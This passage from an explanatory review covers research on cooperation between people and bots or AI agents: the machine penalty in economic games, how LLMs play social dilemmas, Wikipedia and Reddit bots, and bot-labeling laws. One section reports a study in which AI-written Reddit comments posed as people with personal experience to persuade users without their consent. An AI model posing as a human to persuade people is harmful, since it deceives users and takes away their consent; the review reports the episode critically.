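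People may also choose to believe that nobody receives the machine's earnings. Among participants who were given no information about those earnings, 42 per cent said afterwards that the money was not paid out. Only 18 per cent of outsiders, who read the same instructions but had made no selfish choices to justify, thought so.

Guilt and the lack of a beneficiary are hard to separate completely, because people have less to feel guilty about if nobody loses. But a beneficiary does not always remove the penalty. In the experiment by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues, the agent acted on behalf of a person, and people still exploited it more in the repeated games. In some of their 2021 experiments, Karpus and colleagues told participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and many still exploited it in the trust game.

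### Rewards and punishments

Cooperation with machines may also depend on what happens to people who defect. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) studied this with nearly 2,000 people in groups of four. Each group played 20 rounds of a public goods game. Each player received 20 units per round, and the shared pot was multiplied by 1.6. This corresponds to a temptation of r = 1.

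All the players were people, but the researchers told players in some groups that all the others were machines. In some conditions, players could also pay 4 units after each round to give another player 12 units or take 12 away.

| What players could see and do | How much less they contributed with supposed machines (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 units |
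| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 units |
| See each contribution and reward | 2.2 to 5.9 units |
| See each contribution and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 units |
| See each contribution, reward and punish | −1.5 to 2.3 units |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but the penalty for supposed machine partners disappeared only when players had both tools. Even then, the interval includes a penalty of up to about 2 units. Having both tools rather than one raised contributions by 1.8 units with supposed machines and lowered them by 1 unit in groups that knew they were all human, though the decrease could be due to chance. Part of the change in the penalty may therefore have come from lower contributions in the all-human groups.

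Makovi and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how people responded to rewards. People kept contributing about as much as before when they believed their partners were human. When they believed their partners were machines, those who had received two or three rewards tended to cut their next contribution, as if to test whether the rewards would continue. These cuts disappeared when punishment was also possible, although players rarely used it. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, so it needs a separate test.

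A bot that always cooperates may be especially easy for people to test. It keeps giving no matter what they do, so they soon learn that they can contribute less and still benefit.

### Why a fair agent may do better than a cooperative one

Language models can give a machine partner a less predictable character. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,152 Chinese students to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner in each round. Some groups played with other students, and others with agents run by GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. Each player sent two messages before choosing.

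The researchers gave the agents one of three personas. Cooperative agents aimed for the best joint outcome, selfish agents for their own best outcome, and fair agents for a balance that slightly favoured themselves. The researchers did not tell any agent when to cooperate or whether to keep a promise.

Students who knew they were playing with machines cooperated about as much with fair agents as other students did with people, but significantly less with cooperative or selfish agents. Players often agreed in their messages to cooperate but did not always do so. The figures are in an earlier version of the paper, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024).

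| Partner | Agreements the partner broke | Agreements the students broke | Students' estimate of how often other students cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 45% | 45% | 37% |
| Fair agent | 10% | 57% | 54% |
| Cooperative agent | 0% | 68% | 39% |
| Selfish agent | 72% | 79% | 22% |

It seems odd that students cooperated less with a partner that always kept its promises than with one that sometimes broke them. Money does not explain the difference, because students earned more by defecting against either kind of partner and never expected to meet the same one again.

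Wang and colleagues suggest that many people are willing to give up some of their own payoff to cooperate, but only with a partner who would stop cooperating if others took advantage. Fair agents behaved more like such a partner, breaking agreements mostly to avoid a risk or an unequal outcome. A cooperative agent keeps giving whatever happens, so people may not see cooperating with it as a fair exchange. Karpus and colleagues similarly suggest that people may feel they owe less to a machine programmed to cooperate, because it has not given up any interests of its own.

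Students' beliefs about one another may also have mattered. Those who thought that most others cooperated were more likely to cooperate themselves, and estimates of how many others cooperated were highest among students who played with fair agents. Among students who played with cooperative agents, some expected other students to return the agents' cooperation and some expected them to exploit it.

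These results do not show that breaking promises causes people to cooperate, because the personas also affected what the agents wrote and the researchers did not vary broken promises separately. In their fitted curve, students' cooperation rises only from about 32 per cent with agents that never break a promise to a peak of about 37 per cent with agents that break 18 per cent of their promises.

The machine penalty may also have persisted, offset by the fair agents' better behaviour. Fair agents broke far fewer agreements than people did, yet students broke more agreements with the agents than with one another.

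The cooperative agents' poor result must be partly due to how they played or wrote, not only to the label. The main results were the same among other students, who knew only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans".

In an earlier experiment, reported in *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60 to 80 per cent of participants promised to cooperate and did so when their partner proposed cooperation and kept its word. It made no difference whether the partner was a person or an AI.

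This effect differs from the one in Si and colleagues' simulations, where bots that sometimes defected did better because they earned more and so were copied. The students had no such reason to prefer fair agents, and people might not see a bot that defects at random as fair.

### One machine in a group of people

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) found no detectable drop in cooperation in mixed groups. It analysed the choices of 236 people, who played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three people and one bot. Each player received 100 tokens per round, and the pot of contributions grew by half. The temptation to free-ride was about r = 1.25.

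The bot contributed everything, contributed nothing or matched the group's previous average. The researchers described it as a human to some groups and as an AI to others. Participants saw the group's total and their own earnings, but not what each player had contributed.

Contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, whichever label the bot had. The estimated effect of the label was less than half a token, and the data rule out an effect larger than 5 tokens. By comparison, the penalty that Makovi and colleagues measured with group totals was 12 to 20 per cent of what each player received.

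The bot's strategy also made little difference. Simple averages for the different strategies largely overlapped, and groups with the bot that always contributed were only slightly towards the upper end. The main statistical model also found little effect, but it could have missed part of it because it controlled for what the others had contributed in the previous round, and a bot influences people mainly through that amount.

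Mutzner and colleagues attribute these results mainly to participants seeing only total contributions, which kept them from telling the AI's contribution apart from those of two other people. They expect that the label might matter more where people can identify the AI's actions.

The experiment by Makovi and colleagues suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Their participants contributed less with supposed machines even when they saw only totals, and showing individual contributions did not clearly change the gap. But participants who were told that only one or two of the other players were machines contributed as much as those who thought everyone was human.

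The presence of other people therefore seems to matter more than the lack of individual information, a possibility Mutzner and colleagues also consider. In a public goods game, someone who contributes less because of the machine also reduces what the people in the group earn. Neither study tested a mixed group in which players could see what the machine contributed.

That missing case most closely resembles a grid with recognisable bots. As in the mixed groups, a person on a grid cannot defect against only the bots among their neighbours. If bots make up 10 per cent of the population and everyone has four neighbours, about 95 per cent of people have at most one bot neighbour, so the penalty may be small. If half the population are bots, about 69 per cent of people have at least two bot neighbours, and 6 per cent have only bot neighbours.

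Unlike participants in the mixed groups of either study, people on a grid could also see which neighbour always cooperates. This would matter most if people could move. Someone who wanted to defect could look for a place surrounded by labelled bots, where defecting would earn a high payoff and harm few people or none. A person who has chosen the bots as easy targets has little reason to start copying them, whereas a defector in Shi and colleagues' model might do so.

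Labels could also make people less likely to follow the bots' example, because they may not regard a machine's cooperation as a guide to their own behaviour. The bots would then affect people only through payoffs, which in the model of Fu and colleagues is not enough to make cooperation prevail.

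## Bots and AI agents on real platforms

Applying the simulations to an online platform means deciding what the sites, moves and payoffs stand for, because no platform is a grid. Shi and colleagues suggest that friendly bots could move around online communities much as their simulated bots move around the grid.

### From the grid to an online community

The simplest way to apply the spatial game to a real platform is to treat a person's neighbours as the people they interact with in a discussion group, and moving as leaving one group for another. A cooperative bot would be an account that answers questions or fixes mistakes whether or not others help in return. A defector would be someone who takes such help and gives none.

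The payoffs in the grid game do not exactly match those in a forum. A player on the grid pays the cost c once for each neighbour, whereas writing a forum answer takes the same effort however many people read it. Suppose a contributor pays c only once and every neighbour gains b. A cooperator with one more cooperating neighbour than a defector then earns more whenever b is larger than c, so clusters of cooperators would survive much more easily than on the grid. But in a forum where everybody reads everything, there are no separate clusters, and defectors earn more than cooperators.

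Neighbours on the grid also interact equally in both directions, but bots and people on a platform may not. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite data from Twitter (now X) in which 19 per cent of interactions went from bots to people and only 3 per cent from people to bots. Bots can hardly set an example for people who ignore them. The number of bots is less of an obstacle, since estimates put them at 9 to 15 per cent of Twitter's users and some of the simulations needed no more than that. However, the Twitter bots mainly reposted other people's messages.

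The simulated players know what they would earn on the next site. This assumption is more realistic online than in the laboratory, because people can often read a forum before they join it. But they can also belong to many groups at once, so they can join a better group without leaving the old one.

People may also need less help finding new groups than the simulated players did, because recommender systems on many platforms already introduce them to strangers. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes these systems as rewiring social networks.

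People can copy the best earner only if they can see what others earn. Forums that count votes display a score, but users earn it by contributing, so someone who only reads scores nothing. If people there copied the highest scorers, helpful behaviour would spread without bots. Where the gains from free-riding are private, people can't see which free-riders to copy.

Han and colleagues note that models with hard-coded bots also leave out the wide variation among people and machines, ongoing changes in AI law, and the possibility that bots act together because one company or interest group owns them.

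### What deployed bots have done

Wikipedia's bots closely resemble the friendly bots that Shi and colleagues have in mind. They fix errors, add links and identify vandals. Their code is public, and each one needs approval and a tag identifying it as a bot. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, most follow simple rules. People far outnumber the bots, but the bots make a disproportionate share of the edits.

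Researchers studied an outage of ClueBot NG, a bot that removes vandalism from Wikipedia. Other bots and human editors still cleaned up the site, but more slowly than usual, so the bot speeds up the work. The outage does not show whether having the bot makes editors more or less willing to contribute, which is what the simulations are about.

Editors deal mainly with bots that enforce rules, and when they object, they usually question the rule itself. Tsvetkova and colleagues take this as a sign that editors see a bot as an extension of its owner. Editors do not seem to treat the bots as fellow contributors whose example they might follow.

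Wikipedia's bots sometimes undo one another's edits over long periods. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) cites this as an example of persistent conflict between machines, but Tsvetkova and colleagues consider most of these reversals routine maintenance or a reflection of disagreements between the bots' owners.

Many Reddit moderators use a bot called Automod to enforce their community's rules. It takes over menial tasks but does not necessarily save time, because moderators have to keep updating it and answer people it has wrongly banned.

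There is some evidence that people imitate bots. When Reddit users reply to obvious joke bots, they tend to pick up the bot's words and mood. Traders in an online cryptocurrency market bought more after a bot had bought. But neither case shows that people would copy a bot that gives something up for others, because echoing a joke requires no sacrifice and a trader who follows a bot hopes to profit.

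People can also contribute less when a machine helps. On Zooniverse, where volunteers classify scientific data, combining their judgements with a machine's worked better for finding likely supernovae than using either alone, but fewer volunteers stayed once the machine was added. They may have left because they had less to do, rather than to free-ride on the machine.

Records like these show what bots do and how people reply to them, but rarely what anyone gave up or gained by acting. Communities often adopt bots because they already have a problem, so comparing communities with and without bots can be misleading. Covert bots are hard even to count because they behave much like hacked accounts and people who automate some of their posts.

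A stronger test would add helpful bots to randomly chosen groups and measure how much the people in them contribute. Tsvetkova and colleagues consider field experiments promising in communities that already have many bots.

### How current AI agents play

Most of Wikipedia's bots follow fixed rules, but many newer bots run on large language models, and some shop or negotiate for a particular person or company. An operator can still write a bot that always cooperates, but the behavior of agents that other people bring to a platform will depend on their models and instructions. Tests published in 2026 suggest that few of these agents cooperate unconditionally.

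In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven companies play 38 games, including ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. These two figures are not strictly comparable because the smaller models also played one another, while the larger ones played only programmed opponents. Each model's response to its partner's last move is more informative.

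| Player | Cooperates after its partner cooperated | Cooperates after its partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperative bot, for comparison | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

None of these models keeps cooperating with a defector. Claude Opus 4.6 plays almost like tit-for-tat. This may be an advantage, because bots that played similarly to tit-for-tat did better than unconditional cooperators in Fu and colleagues' model.

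Cooperation may also depend on whether the game will continue. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round but never in the tenth and last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in that round.

A model update can change how often an agent cooperates. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. Companies keep replacing their models, so these percentages are a poor guide to the agents in use now.

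The same model can also behave very differently in another experiment. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it chose without reasoning first. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), several small open models cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time when their partners kept changing, compared with an average of 28.5 per cent for people under similar conditions. But a model that cooperates often might not keep cooperating with someone who takes advantage of it.

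Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with partners that followed fixed rules. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120 units, an equal share of which is 20 per player, a disaster may wipe out whatever the players have kept.

The researchers put each model in a group with five partners who never contributed, so the group could not reach the target.

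| Model | Total contributed | Part contributed after the target was out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 11.1 |

Three of the models stopped contributing once it was pointless. The other two kept contributing, which may be partly due to arithmetic errors, since the agents had to work out the pool's total themselves. Grok 4.20 behaved most like a cooperative bot. In groups of its own copies, it contributed 37.4 units on average even when there was no risk of disaster and the contributions achieved nothing.

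Even Grok's generosity depended on how its instructions were worded. With one rewording, its average contribution across low and high risk fell from 35.1 to 20.6 units. When there was no risk, telling Claude Haiku 4.5 that only its own payoff mattered cut its contribution from 18 units to 0.3. People who deploy agents for their own benefit may well give them similar instructions.

Most of the other models contributed less in groups with more Grok players. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok players. Giving less is partly sensible in this game, since contributions above the target of 120 are wasted. But it also shows that a generous player can lead others to give less, even while helping the group succeed.

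Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, studied how much AI agents differ from one another. They ran 540 agents in groups that drew on a shared stock, then asked each agent how much it would take for every possible average taken by the others. A single type, the conditional cooperator, made up 92 per cent of agents run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 95 per cent on Amazon's Nova Pro and 100 per cent on Llama 4 Maverick. None of the agents was a free rider, whereas about 30 per cent of people are in human samples, which come from a different game.

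This is weaker evidence of cooperativeness than it seems, because the agents faced no real dilemma. They always received what they asked for, and what one agent took never affected another. Downes and colleagues acknowledge that there was nothing to free-ride on.

In one version, agents needed to take at least 13.75 units per round on average to stay solvent. Taking more would have harmed nobody, but 22 to 32 per cent of agents, depending on the model, went bankrupt. They may have been responding to the description of a shared resource instead of the actual payoffs.

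If many accounts on a platform run on the same model, they may all respond to a situation in the same way, unlike the same number of people.

### When the law requires a label

The bots in the simulations go unrecognised, but in the European Union, many AI systems must now identify themselves.

Under *Article 50* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. People must learn this no later than the first interaction, unless it is already obvious. Providers are the companies and others that develop an AI system or offer it under their own name.

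The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and a grace period until 2 December covered only the marking of AI-generated content.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published in July, list AI bots on social networks among the systems that the duty covers. AI agents must also disclose whom they are acting for. The duty does not cover simple automatic replies that follow fixed rules, because they do not count as AI.

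The cooperative bot in the grid models follows one fixed rule, so it might not need a label under this article. But a bot that could pass for a person in conversation would probably need a language model, and the labeling duty would then apply.

It is less clear whether companies must label likes and shares by AI agents. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, an analysis from before the duty took effect, describes this as uncertain. The guidelines count both actions and words as interaction, but only in an exchange with a "genuine conversational or responsive character".

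California's bot law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, is much narrower. It bans misleading people online about a bot's identity to deceive them into buying or selling something or to influence their vote. The law has been in force since July 2019, according to the legal tracker ungovr. Under this law, a bot that only helps people does not have to identify itself.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which would widen the law, stalled in committee in August 2025. In September 2026, California banned companies with revenue above $500 million from presenting customer service chatbots as human (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026). This ban would not cover a friendly bot in a discussion forum.

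How much a label reduces a bot's effect probably depends on how the bot helps. Wikipedia's bots are labeled but still effective, because a repaired link is equally useful whether a person or a bot repaired it. The machine penalty is a bigger problem for a bot meant to make people more cooperative. The EU's requirement that agents disclose whom they act for might reduce this penalty, since people in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment were more generous to machines that earned money for a person.

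### The undisclosed accounts on Reddit

In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been posting AI-written comments there for months. The researchers wanted to test whether AI could change people's minds in an ordinary discussion. They did not tell the users, and some accounts posed as people with relevant personal experience, such as a trauma counsellor.

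The researchers argued that telling users about the test would have made it unrealistic, and said they had checked the comments for harmful content. The moderators objected that nobody had consented and that the forum banned undisclosed AI content. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

These accounts were trying to persuade people, so the episode is not evidence of how cooperative bots affect cooperation. But hidden cooperative bots would raise the same question of consent. People who learned that some of their most helpful neighbours were bots might also trust their other neighbours less.

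The EU's disclosure duty might not prevent a similar study. The European Commission exempts AI systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research, although research ethics and data protection rules still apply. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest using covert bots only where bots already exist, and only for actions that are neither unusual nor harmful. They warn that users may object even then.

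### Who pays when people exploit a bot

When a bot cooperates with people who give nothing back, somebody has to bear the loss, which the simulations largely leave out. On the grid at r = 0.2, a bot with four defecting neighbours loses 0.8 per round, but this does not count against the result.

On a platform, the burden would fall on whoever runs the bot or owns what it gives away. Reddit's moderators spend time on Automod's rules and on complaints. Affonso points out that when an agent acts for a customer, the behaviour of the underlying model determines what the customer receives. An agent that always cooperated would give away its owner's money. In Huynh and colleagues' mixed groups, Grok 4.20 contributed the most and earned less than every other model.

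Yasseri and colleagues note that people may feel less obliged to return a machine's cooperation, so a bot owner's losses could continue. Private owners therefore have little reason to send cooperative bots into a community. A platform's operator might do so if it valued the benefit to the whole community more than the bots' losses.
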